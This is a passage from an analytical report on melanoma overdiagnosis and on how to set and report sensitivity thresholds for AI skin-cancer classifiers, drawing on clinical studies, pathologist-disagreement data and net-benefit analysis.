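Dermatologists cut out about eight moles for every melanoma, according to a 2019 review cited by Smak Gregoor and colleagues. The number varies widely with the patients and the method. In one group of high-risk German patients, outpatient care led to 23.3 excisions per melanoma and a specialised imaging clinic led to 2.4 (*Comparison of Extended Skin Cancer Screening Using a Three-Step Advanced Imaging Programme*).

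Schreieder, Zenderowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background* that doctors at the University Hospital Regensburg needed fewer procedures per melanoma in older patients. In New York, ADAE also produced fewer false positives per melanoma in older patients.

Doctors can examine a flagged lesion with a second test before deciding whether to biopsy it. *Effect of Reflectance Confocal Microscopy for Suspect Lesions on Diagnostic Accuracy* reports a randomised trial of one such test, a laser microscope that shows the cells in living skin. In the group with standard care, doctors removed 1,556 lesions and found 294 melanomas, or 5.3 excisions per melanoma. In an equally large group whose lesions were also examined with the microscope, they removed 836 and found 278 melanomas, or 3.0 excisions per melanoma. The second test avoided about 720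 excisions, and the difference of 16 melanomas could be due to chance.

There is little evidence on how a needless biopsy affects the patient. In a German study cited in *Screening for Skin Cancer*, an evidence review for the US Preventive Services Task Force, 27 patients rated the scars from 56 shave biopsies and called four of them poor. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 percent. The Task Force found only two studies of lasting cosmetic or psychological harm from screening, with a total of 232 people, and they showed little or none. These findings are reassuring about the typical biopsy but provide little evidence about rare complications or the effect of waiting days for a result.

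The DermaSensor reader studies imply 48 to 101 extra unnecessary referrals per 1,000 lesions. In a dermatology clinic that is already full, each would take an appointment from another patient. This delay is an inference, because none of the studies discussed here measured how much longer other patients waited or whether any of them had a cancer that grew in the meantime.

### When the pathologist confirms a melanoma

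A confirmed melanoma usually leads to a second, wider excision and years of check-ups, even if the melanoma would never have caused harm. Greco and colleagues report that patients with melanoma in situ may fear recurrence as much as patients with invasive melanoma do. The dermatologist Adewole Adamson said in Undark's *Are We Screening Too Much for Skin Cancer?* (2021) that a diagnosis can also prevent people from getting life insurance, and that some of his patients feel guilty because they think they caused their cancer.

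An Australian estimate cited by Greco and colleagues puts the first-year cost of overdiagnosed in-situ melanomas at about 18 million Australian dollars a year. They suggest treatment alone may cost over $100 million in the United States, assuming 60 percent of the roughly 107,000 in-situ cases a year are overdiagnosed.

Doctors can't tell which patients have been overdiagnosed, so the evidence comes from whole populations. In 2021 H. Gilbert Welch, Benjamin Mazer and Adamson argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that doctors were looking harder, taking more biopsies and calling more borderline lesions cancer. ecancer reports that American melanoma diagnoses were six times as high as 40 years earlier, while deaths had stayed generally stable. If the extra melanomas had been dangerous, deaths should have risen too, unless something else was preventing deaths at the same rate.

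In Denmark, too, in-situ melanoma diagnoses rose sharply between 1999 and 2019, by 476 percent in men and 357 percent in women, according to a study summarised by Greco and colleagues. Biopsy rates had more than doubled by 2011. Deaths from melanoma showed no significant trend. *Global epidemiological trends in the incidence and mortality for melanoma* (Cirillo, 2025) finds diagnoses far outpacing deaths in most countries.

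Patients' ages are another clue. In Queensland, Scotland and the white population of the United States, patients with in-situ melanoma were on average as old as those with invasive melanoma, or older. They should be younger if every invasive melanoma began in situ and every in-situ melanoma went on to invade.

### How much overdiagnosis is there?

Estimates of melanoma overdiagnosis range widely. In *Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA* (2024), Adamson, Naik and colleagues compared the lifetime risk of a melanoma diagnosis in 1975 and 2018, adjusting for longer lives and changes in risk factors, and treated the increase as overdiagnosis. The risk rose from 3.2 to 6.4 percent for white men and from 1.6 to 4.5 percent for white women. By this method, about half of the 2018 diagnoses in white men and 65 percent of those in white women were overdiagnosis. For in-situ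 melanoma alone, their estimates are 89 percent in men and 85 percent in women.

Screening brings many diagnoses forward, which temporarily inflates the yearly count even if every case is dangerous. Using lifetime risk avoids this problem, because screening raises the share of people ever diagnosed only by finding melanomas that would never have come to light. The weak point is the adjustment for risk factors. If the true risk rose more than Adamson and colleagues allowed for, they counted some dangerous melanomas as harmless. They also missed any overdiagnosis that already existed in 1975.

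An earlier study by Adamson's group estimated overdiagnosis at about 60 percent, using trends in Black Americans as the comparison. Adamson told Dermatology Times that this approach had its own doubtful assumptions and that researchers need several methods. A review of 28 studies, cited in *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* (2026), found estimates from 29 to 60 percent. According to the Dutch study, overdiagnosis is hard to estimate largely because researchers lack unscreened populations for comparison and don't know how early melanomas behave if left alone.

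### Sun, treatment and early detection

The critics of Welch and colleagues mostly accept that overdiagnosis exists. Martin Weinstock, a dermatologist and epidemiologist at Brown University, told Undark that there was "for sure" some overdiagnosis, but also a real increase in melanoma caused by ultraviolet light. Studies suggest that such exposure roughly doubles a person's risk. Adamson replied that even if nobody had been sunburned in the 1970s and everybody was today, diagnoses would only have doubled, whereas they rose sixfold. Weinstock distrusts those studies because they rely on people's memories of their time in the sun.

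The share of diagnoses that are excess also depends on how much incidence rose. *Advances in melanoma* puts the increase in US incidence at only threefold over four decades, perhaps because it leaves out in-situ cases. If the true risk doubled, a sixfold rise would mean that two-thirds of today's diagnoses are excess, while a threefold rise would mean that one-third are.

Better treatment is unlikely to have kept deaths level through a real sixfold rise in dangerous melanomas. The chance of dying from one would have had to fall by five-sixths as cases rose, yet until recently, patients whose melanoma had spread to other organs typically lived only 8 to 12 months. New drugs probably explain the recent fall in deaths, but they came too late to explain the flat mortality of the decades before. A real doubling is easier to reconcile with flat mortality, because the chance of dying would only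 have had to halve.

Early detection could have prevented some melanoma deaths. Bruce Thiers, president of the American Academy of Dermatology, told Undark that its free screening programme had found more than 31,500 suspected melanomas in 2.8 million checks since 1985 and may have saved lives. A count of suspected melanomas can't show this, because it would be just as high if most of them were harmless. A fall in thick melanomas or in deaths would be better evidence. A large American screening initiative found more thin melanomas but no fewer thick ones, according to Greco and colleagues, and Germany's national programme showed no reduction in deaths after five years.

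Patients diagnosed at an earlier stage die of melanoma less often, but overdiagnosis would produce the same result because adding harmless lesions to the early-stage group improves its survival. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Skin Cancer* concludes that the evidence is insufficient to weigh the benefits of visual screening against its harms. A 2025 study cited by Greco and colleagues offers some support for early detection. It found that invasive melanoma declined in Iceland as in-situ melanoma rose, possibly because doctors were removing melanomas before they invaded, though a change in exposure to ultraviolet light could also explain the decline.

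The most convincing explanation is a mix of overdiagnosis and real changes in risk that varies by group. Kurtansky, Dusza and colleagues (2022), in *An epidemiologic analysis of melanoma overdiagnosis in the United States, 1975–2017*, found trends suggesting overdiagnosis alone in white women aged 55 to 74, and overdiagnosis plus a real increase in risk in older white men. In younger people, risk seemed to be falling. The same proportion of extra diagnoses could therefore include more melanomas that are dangerous among older men than among older women.

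The balance of benefit and harm may be worse for people with darker skin. *Incidence of melanoma in situ among racial and ethnic minorities* reports that in-situ diagnoses rose sharply from a low level among non-White Americans, without a fall in invasive melanoma. It warns that groups with low melanoma mortality may have more overdiagnosis and more benign biopsies per melanoma.

### How a lower threshold could add to it

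The claim that classifiers will increase overdiagnosis is an inference from how many more benign lesions a lower threshold flags, how much pathologists disagree about biopsies, and what happens when doctors examine more skin. In QSkin, a large Australian cohort, people who had skin examinations went on to have more biopsies and more melanoma diagnoses, especially of melanoma in situ. No study has followed patients from a change in a classifier's threshold to the diagnosis of a harmless melanoma, and Greco and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for AI at the population level is limited.

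Lowering a classifier's threshold can lead to overdiagnosed melanoma in two ways. The extra biopsies may find a real melanoma that would have stayed harmless, or a pathologist may call a benign mole melanoma. The second is strictly a misdiagnosis, but the patient gets the same treatment and usually never learns of the error.

Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, measured how often pathologists disagree. They gave 187 American pathologists slides from 240 biopsies of moles and melanomas, and 36 to 39 of them read each slide. Three experienced specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read their slides again without being told they were the same ones.

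| Type of lesion | Readings that matched the specialists' diagnosis | Pathologist repeated their own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or mildly atypical mole | 92% | 77% |
| Moderately atypical mole | 25% | 35% |
| Severely atypical mole or melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% |
| Early invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

The study included a much higher share of difficult lesions than routine practice does. After adjusting for this, Elmore and colleagues estimate that the specialists would confirm 83 percent of diagnoses. They would reclassify 16 percent of lesions diagnosed as invasive melanoma as benign, and only 0.5 percent of lesions diagnosed as benign as invasive melanoma. But benign lesions are so much more common that the two errors occur in similar numbers, with about 52 benign lesions called invasive for every 41 invasive melanomas called benign.

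So disagreement between pathologists hardly changes the number of invasive melanomas diagnosed on its own. Extra biopsies of benign moles increase it, because pathologists can mislabel these moles as melanoma, and there are no missed melanomas among them to offset those errors. By the study's counts, pathologists would call about 6 of every 1,000 benign moles invasive melanoma and put another 27 in the category that combines severe atypia with melanoma in situ.

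In the bell-curve model of a classifier like ADAE, raising the sensitivity target from 95 to 99 percent adds about 32 false positives for each extra melanoma found. If 44 percent of those false positives are moles, as in the Marchetti study, and doctors biopsy all of those moles, there would be about one benign mole labelled invasive and four placed in the severe-atypia or in-situ category for every ten extra melanomas found. These estimates may be too high, because the pathologists had one slide per case and could not order further tests or ask a colleague. Or they may be too low, because the moles a classifier flags probably look more atypical than most.

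More recent studies suggest that pathologists wrongly diagnose melanoma more often than they miss it. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight experts reviewed 792 lesions from German hospitals. The panel changed 41 of the local pathologists' melanomas, about one in seven, to another diagnosis, and changed only 15 moles to melanoma. All eight experts agreed on 10 of the 73 in-situ melanomas, and the share of slides that each expert called in situ ranged from 5 to 19 percent. In a 2026 study of 1,491 lesions, cited by Greco and colleagues, reviewers disagreed with the first diagnosis in a third of cases, and in 72 percent of those they changed it to a benign one.

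One German hospital's diagnoses differed from the panel's in only 6 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 19 percent at the other larger hospitals. It requires two people to confirm every melanoma. It also uses special stains routinely and often examines unclear lesions with a confocal microscope before surgery, so the second reader may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

### Classifiers trained on disputed labels

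A classifier learns what melanoma looks like from these diagnoses, and *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (Adamson and Welch, 2019) argues that it will therefore have the same problem. Doctors want to know whether a growth will cause symptoms or death, but a pathologist sees only how it looks on one day. According to Health Imaging, Adamson and Welch expect machine diagnoses to be more consistent than human ones, but not necessarily more meaningful. A classifier could match the majority opinion of pathologists perfectly and still find thousands of melanomas that would never have harmed anyone.

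Adamson also worries about a feedback loop in which harmless lesions that doctors label as cancer become training data for the next generation of software. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Wrong labels can also increase the number of false positives at a fixed sensitivity target. The German panel relabelled about 8 percent of the local pathologists' melanomas as moles. Suppose that 8 of every 100 "melanomas" in a developer's sample are really benign moles, and that the classifier scores them like any other mole. Even if it flags all 92 true melanomas, it must also flag 3 of the 8 mislabelled moles to reach a 95 percent target. It would then flag about 38 percent of all moles, for a specificity of about 62 percent among moles. The real loss of specificity is smaller because disputed moles tend to look more suspicious than ordinary ones, but they are still likely to be among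 the low-scoring "melanomas" that determine the threshold.

Specificity doesn't count mislabelled or overdiagnosed melanomas as errors, because both are recorded as true positives. In the Marchetti study, ADAE flagged 410 lesions and found 92 melanomas, 48 of them in situ. If the estimates by Adamson and colleagues applied to these patients, about 42 of the in-situ melanomas would never have caused harm. ADAE would then have flagged about eight lesions for each melanoma that wasn't overdiagnosed, instead of 4.5 for each melanoma found, but its published sensitivity and specificity would be the same. This is only an illustration, because patients at a cancer centre may differ from the general population.

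It is also unclear whether the last few melanomas that a lower threshold catches are mostly harmless. The four melanomas that Nevus Doctor and Mole Expert missed at 95 percent sensitivity were all in situ, but two of the three that ADAE missed in New York were invasive.

Cancerworld reports that Adamson and Welch suggest using more categories than "cancer" and "not cancer". If disputed lesions had their own category, a developer could set the sensitivity target using only melanomas that every pathologist recognises, which would be 107 of 272 in the German panel. The threshold could then probably be higher, but some of the other 165 may be dangerous, and pathologists can't yet reliably tell which.

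## Ways to choose the threshold

Every threshold implies how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to detect one more melanoma, but a developer who sets a 95 percent sensitivity target never has to state that number. Decision analysis starts from that number. Other approaches use different thresholds for different patients, refer uncertain lesions to a person, or improve the classifier so that it produces fewer false positives at the same sensitivity.

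### A minimum sensitivity

The best argument for a sensitivity floor is that outsiders can check it. They only have to count how many of a set of confirmed melanomas the classifier flagged, without estimating how common melanoma is or converting scores into risks. In the clinical studies, sensitivity also stayed close to its target while specificity fell well below the earlier figures, so developers can more or less meet a floor. A floor also protects patients, because a company that sells software to reduce referrals could otherwise raise specificity by missing more cancers.

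A minimum sensitivity does not limit false positives. A regulator could also set a minimum specificity, but a sensible choice of that number depends on how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed melanoma.

### Weighing a miss against a needless biopsy

Suppose a patient would accept a biopsy if the chance of melanoma were above 5 percent, but not if it were lower. At exactly 5 percent, the two options are equally good for that patient. Of 100 patients at that risk, 5 have melanoma and 95 don't, so missing 5 melanomas is as bad as doing 95 needless biopsies, which makes one missed melanoma as bad as 19 needless biopsies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* makes the same argument about prostate biopsies. A man who would accept one at a risk of 20 percent or more implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless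 biopsy.

Net benefit uses this exchange rate to combine both kinds of result in one number:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ lesions) − (false positives ÷ lesions) × (risk threshold ÷ (1 − risk threshold))

At a 5 percent risk threshold, the last factor is 1/19. In the Marchetti study, ADAE flagged 92 melanomas and 318 other lesions. The 318 false positives offset 16.7 of the melanomas, leaving 75.3 across 603 lesions, or 12.5 per 100. This is equivalent to finding 12.5 melanomas per 100 lesions with no needless biopsies.

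The dermatologists in the study also said what they would do after seeing ADAE's score, although every lesion still went to biopsy. They would have biopsied 91 of the 95 melanomas and skipped biopsy for 171 of the 508 other lesions. The next table compares their choices with two simpler policies.

| Policy, at a 5% risk threshold | Melanomas biopsied | Other lesions biopsied | Net benefit per 100 lesions | Biopsies saved per 100 lesions |
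|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everything | 95 | 508 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Follow ADAE's threshold | 92 | 318 | 12.5 | 22 |
| Dermatologists' choices after seeing ADAE | 91 | 337 | 12.1 | 16 |

The last column is the number of biopsies avoided minus 19 for each missed melanoma. Rotemberg defines net avoidable biopsies this way in *Reporting Summary*, a methods checklist for the study. Marchetti and colleagues estimate that the dermatologists' choices save about 15 to 20 biopsies per 100. They left out the basal and squamous cell carcinomas, which changes the figures in the table by less than one biopsy.

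The dermatologists would have done slightly better by following ADAE. They would have left four melanomas alone, all of them invasive, and ADAE had flagged three of these. But the gap of six biopsies per 100 is uncertain, because a single melanoma accounts for half of it. ADAE's own saving is uncertain for the same reason, ranging from about 5 to 28 biopsies per 100 across the confidence interval for its sensitivity.

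It is also unclear how much of the dermatologists' reduction in biopsies was due to ADAE. They had already recommended a biopsy for every lesion, and they reconsidered only after seeing its score. Some might have changed their minds if asked again without it.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* argues that a model is useless for decisions without an exchange rate between misses and needless biopsies, since a doctor who doesn't know whether a 40 percent risk is high or low can't act on it. People may reasonably doubt that anyone knows the right rate, so researchers can also plot net benefit across a range of plausible risk thresholds, which is called a decision curve. Marchetti and colleagues used a range of 2 to 20 percent and found that the dermatologists' choices were at least as good as biopsying everything across that range. Based on the counts alone,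 the choices are better than biopsying everything if one miss equals fewer than about 43 needless biopsies, which corresponds to a risk threshold above about 2.3 percent.

A decision curve compares policies at one threshold at a time, which is awkward for a clinic whose patients disagree about how many false positives are acceptable for each additional cancer detected. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) criticises this limitation and derives a way to average net benefit over a range of thresholds.

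A clinic can't apply a 5 percent risk threshold directly to ADAE's scores, because they are negative numbers, not calibrated risks. It can instead use the method in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022), plotting how often melanoma occurs at each score and setting the threshold where the frequency reaches 5 percent. This requires diagnoses from the clinic's own patients, and a small clinic will have few melanomas near that score.

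Asking doctors to supply the risk estimate doesn't avoid the problem. Seeing ADAE's score improved the dermatologists' ranking of lesions, raising their AUROC from 0.780 to 0.816. But it also raised their average estimate of the chance of melanoma from 20 to 24 percent, when the true rate was 16 percent.

### What a 95 percent floor implies

If someone insists that 95 percent sensitivity is right for a clinic, it is possible to work out how bad they must think a miss is. Lowering the threshold slightly finds a few more melanomas and adds some false positives. At the best threshold, the last melanoma found costs exactly as many false positives as it is worth. That number is:

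false positives that equal one miss = (non-melanomas ÷ melanomas) ÷ slope of the ROC curve

The slope of the ROC curve is the gain in sensitivity for each point added to the false-positive rate. In the bell-curve model of the Marchetti study, it is 0.26 at 95 percent sensitivity. The study had 5.3 non-melanomas per melanoma, so catching one more melanoma at that point adds about 20 false positives. Setting the threshold there therefore treats one miss as equal to about 20 false positives, close to the 19 that correspond to the 5 percent risk threshold.

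The next table repeats the calculation for other populations and shows where a 5 percent risk threshold would put the operating point in each. The last row uses the contest's AUROC.

| Lesions | Non-melanomas per melanoma | False positives that equal one miss, at 95% sensitivity | Sensitivity at a 5% risk threshold | Specificity at a 5% risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German hospitals | 1.4 | 5 | 99% | 36% |
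| Marchetti study | 5.3 | 20 | 94% | 47% |
| 2020 contest images | 41 | 127 | 79% | 93% |
| One melanoma per 1,000 lesions | 999 | about 3,100 | 29% | 99.8% |

The same sensitivity floor therefore implies very different trade-offs between missed melanomas and needless biopsies in different clinics. Where melanoma is common, the floor can even be too low. *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Heinlein and colleagues, reports that ADAE cleared 618 harmless lesions and missed 51 melanomas at its looser target of 85 percent, or about 12 biopsies avoided per miss. If a miss is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, removing every lesion would have been better than using ADAE at that target.

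The best cut-off for a real classifier also depends on how common melanoma is. Diaz-Ramón, Gardeazabal and colleagues (2023), in *Melanoma Clinical Decision Support System*, tested a classifier for ordinary photographs at three cut-offs. Sensitivity and specificity were 97 and 75 percent at the first, 92 and 92 percent at the second, and 87 and 93 percent at the third. If one missed melanoma counts as much as 19 false positives, the first cut-off is best where melanoma makes up 16 percent of lesions, because it adds 17 false positives per extra melanoma found compared with the second. At 2.4 percent melanoma, it adds 130, so the second cut-off is best. At 1 percent, the second adds 33 compared with the third, so the third is best.

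Whether 3,100 needless biopsies per melanoma is too many depends on how the harm of a biopsy compares with the life lost to a missed melanoma. An earlier estimate put that loss at about eight years. If it is only a quarter of that, or two years, a floor that equates a miss with 20 needless biopsies implies that each biopsy is as bad as losing five weeks of life. At 127 biopsies, the figure is about six days, and at 3,100 it is less than six hours. Many patients would accept a biopsy to gain six days, so by this measure the floor looks too low in the New York clinics and reasonable for the contest images.

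But that estimate leaves out missed melanomas that never grow, which do the patient no harm. If only one miss in ten shortened a life by two years, the six hours would fall to about half an hour. A biopsy can easily take that long, even without counting the wait, the scar or the chance of a wrong diagnosis. This makes the sensitivity floor very hard to defend for a service that photographs every mole.

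In such a service, the 5 percent risk threshold would miss 71 percent of melanomas. It could still be the right threshold for biopsies, but the result suggests that most flagged lesions should get something other than a biopsy. If they get a closer look that does a tenth as much harm as a needless biopsy, the same reasoning supports a risk threshold of about 0.5 percent.

### Thresholds for groups and sites

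Two people with harmless moles should arguably have the same chance of a needless biopsy, whatever their age or skin colour. A shared threshold often gives them different chances. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 models on one hospital's chest X-rays and found a significant gap in false-positive rate between race groups in 107 of them, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, because the models' ranking of X-rays was not the problem, but they did not test whether doing so helps.

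However, equalising error rates can hurt the people it is meant to help. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) give an example from diabetes screening in *Designing equitable algorithms*. They assume screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5 percent. At that threshold, 1.7 percent of white patients with diabetes go unscreened, compared with less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9 percent for white patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7 percent. But white patients with a risk between 0.9 and 1.5 percent would then have a test that isn't worthwhile for them, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5 and 2.5 percent would miss screening they should have.

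In the Marchetti study, specificity was lower for patients aged 65 and over than for younger patients, for whom it was 46 percent. In the bell-curve model, raising the threshold for the older group until its specificity matched would spare about 43 of the 196 older patients with harmless lesions a biopsy, but would miss about 3 more of the group's 59 melanomas. That is roughly 13 biopsies avoided per additional missed melanoma, which is not worthwhile if one missed melanoma is considered as bad as 19 unnecessary biopsies.

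Setting each age group's threshold to reach 95 percent sensitivity would also weigh errors differently by age, equating one miss with about 34 false positives in younger patients but only 12 in older ones. A clinic could defend that difference because younger patients have more years of life to lose, but it should do so openly.

Pfohl and colleagues show that one risk threshold gives every group its highest net benefit if scores are calibrated in every group and the harm from a miss, like the harm from a false positive, is the same across groups. They tested this on models that predict heart disease and stroke to guide statin use. Training methods designed to equalise performance across groups typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training with a well-chosen threshold.

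This argument still allows a separate score threshold for a group whose risk the classifier overstates. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that diagnoses are equally accurate across groups and that there are enough appointments for everyone above the threshold.

Limited capacity affects which threshold is best. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) modelled lung-cancer screening when only 3 percent of people could have a scan. Lowering the risk threshold for the most deprived fifth of the population could improve that group's result by up to 4.2 points per 10,000 people, where one point is one person free of the disease. The whole population's result would fall by at most 0.8 points. A dermatology service with too few appointments could make a similar choice. The paper warns against closing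 gaps by making the better-off group worse. In its diabetes example, screening a random 5 percent of people narrowed the gap between ethnic groups only by harming both.

Small samples are a problem even when the method for choosing a threshold is sound. A clinic needs 59 melanomas to set a threshold for 95 percent sensitivity with confidence, and no skin type or body site in the Marchetti study had that many.

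A biopsy threshold that explicitly depends on race would also be an obvious target for a legal challenge. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that some legal scholars think certain uses of algorithms may conflict with constitutional or regulatory protections for racial and ethnic groups. The human review that NICE requires for darker skin also treats groups differently, but it does not change DERM's threshold.

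Setting a separate threshold for each camera or clinic avoids most of these legal and moral difficulties. If one camera raises every score, correcting for it treats patients more equally. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lotter, who reduced a gap in missed disease between race groups by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views. But a clinic may have low specificity because it sees harder lesions, as was probably true of the German hospital with 33 percent specificity. Raising the threshold at such a clinic would lead to missed cancers. Photographing the same lesions with each camera would show whether the equipment is raising the scores, without waiting for diagnoses.

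### Two thresholds and a middle band

With a single threshold, a lesion scoring just above it gets a biopsy and one scoring just below it does not, though their risks are nearly the same. A service could instead use two thresholds, clearing lesions below the lower one, biopsying those above the upper one, and sending the rest for human review or a second test.

The width of the middle band depends on how good and how burdensome the second test is. In the trial of confocal microscopy described earlier, the microscope group had about 44 percent as many needless excisions as the standard group and 95 percent as many melanomas found. Suppose the second test therefore sends 44 percent of harmless lesions to biopsy and misses 5 percent of melanomas. Suppose also that the test itself is a fifth as bad as a needless biopsy, and that a miss equals 19. For a lesion with melanoma risk p, the expected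 harms, measured in needless biopsies, are:

- clearing the lesion: 19p
- immediate biopsy: 1 − p
- second test: 0.2 + 0.05 × 19p + 0.44 × (1 − p)

Using the second test does the least harm when the risk is between about 3.5 and 24 percent. If the test were half as harmful as a needless biopsy, this range would disappear, and a single threshold at 5 percent would be best.

The dermatologists in the Marchetti study created their own middle band. After seeing ADAE's scores, they chose biopsy for 428 lesions, monitoring or another test for 116, and routine follow-up for 59. There were two melanomas in the middle group and two in the follow-up group. These are too few to show whether the doctors drew the lower boundary in the right place, but any melanoma below that boundary would miss the extra monitoring or testing.

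Human review can also use up the time that the software was supposed to save. NICE cites an estimate that if DERM alone has 95 percent sensitivity, a professional's review could raise this to about 98 percent but lower specificity. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports that DERM's version A cleared 1,561 patients, and the second readers sent 583 of them to the hospital, which found 12 skin cancers. That is about 49 extra hospital reviews for each cancer found. With version B, the second readers found no skin cancers.

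Those readers checked every cleared patient, whereas a middle band requires review of only the borderline cases. If the 12 cancers had scores just below DERM's thresholds, the smaller review would have caught them with far less work. The published counts don't include the scores, so it is impossible to tell from them, but the company could check its own records.

### A better classifier

Changing the threshold trades misses against false positives, and only better information reduces both. In the bell-curve model, raising the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.95 at 95 percent sensitivity would prevent about 150 false positives among the 508 non-melanomas in the Marchetti study, with no extra misses.

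Adding the patient's age is easy but would have little effect. Age alone had an AUROC of 0.649 in that study. Even if age were independent of ADAE's score, adding it would raise specificity at 95 percent sensitivity only from 45 to 48 percent in the model. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of ADAE's networks already use age. In the same model, a second source of information as good as ADAE and independent of it would raise specificity to 69 percent, but it would be much harder to find.

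Earlier photographs of the same lesion could help, because ADAE analyzes a single image and can't detect whether a mole has changed. In the Marchetti study, however, dermatologists biopsied 337 lesions at least partly because they had changed, and 13 percent of these were melanomas, compared with 19 percent of the rest. Doctors may biopsy a changing mole even when it looks harmless, which would lower the first figure. Combining change with appearance could still be useful, but it would need testing on lesions that doctors left alone as well as those they removed.

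Including personal characteristics in the risk estimate itself can improve decisions for every group. In the diabetes example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that leaving out race and ethnicity would deny screening to nearly 14 percent of Asian patients who would benefit from it and give about 9 percent of white patients screening that wasn't worthwhile. A melanoma classifier could similarly use age or skin colour, provided the training data include enough melanomas from each group.

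Developers can also change what a classifier learns to optimise. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, propose training a model on a smooth approximation of net benefit, to focus training on the risk thresholds that matter to doctors. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, penalise a model during training for the groups whose scores deviate most. On two collections of medical images, this narrowed gaps in error rates with little effect on AUROC. A narrower gap doesn't prove that any patient is better off, and Pfohl and colleagues' results are a reason to check net benefit in each group too.

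Waiting for a better classifier is only a partial answer, because the new classifier will still need a threshold. Its improvement also may not hold outside the archive, as happened with the third-placed contest entry.

### What a deployment report should contain

A hospital that uses a classifier should publish enough for others to judge its threshold, starting with how many lesions the software assessed, how many were melanomas, and how the lesions reached the service. The local share of melanomas lets readers calculate the positive predictive value and the trade-off between false positives and missed melanomas that the threshold implies.

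The report should give specificity for each patient group with a confidence interval. DERM's specificity of 44 percent on skin types V and VI has an interval of about 34 to 55 percent. Clinics also have to record each patient's group. Skin type was missing for 63 percent of the Birmingham lesions that version A assessed, and the company did not collect sex or ethnicity. NICE's clinical experts advise measuring skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which estimates melanin more accurately than the Fitzpatrick scale.

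Achieved sensitivity is harder to report, because patients with unflagged lesions rarely have a biopsy. The study of DERM recommends that manufacturers and hospitals search for patients who return with a cancer in the same lesion, and that experts investigate every miss. It also suggests removing the second reader only after the software has met its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites. It would be better to require a minimum number of melanomas than a minimum number of months. Six months of version B in West Suffolk, for example, included only 18 melanomas.

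Hospitals also need to agree in advance when to investigate the threshold. One option is to investigate if the classifier misses 10 or more of the last 100 melanomas. With a true sensitivity of 95 percent, this would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. If all scores fell by half a standard deviation, the rule would detect the problem more than 80 percent of the time, but a hospital might need years to collect 100 melanomas. Hospitals could get an earlier warning by tracking the share of lesions flagged, which doesn't require any diagnoses. In the model, the same fall in scores would reduce that share from 62 to 44 percent, which should be noticeable within about the first 100 lesions.

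A software update can change the scores, so the old threshold may no longer give the same sensitivity and specificity. Before switching, the manufacturer should run both versions on the same stored images with known diagnoses, set the new threshold by the rule used for the old one, and publish both operating points. Using the same images would avoid the problem with DERM's update, when the patients changed along with the software, making their effects hard to separate. After the switch, the hospital should restart its count of melanomas and keep the second reader until the new version has assessed enough of them.
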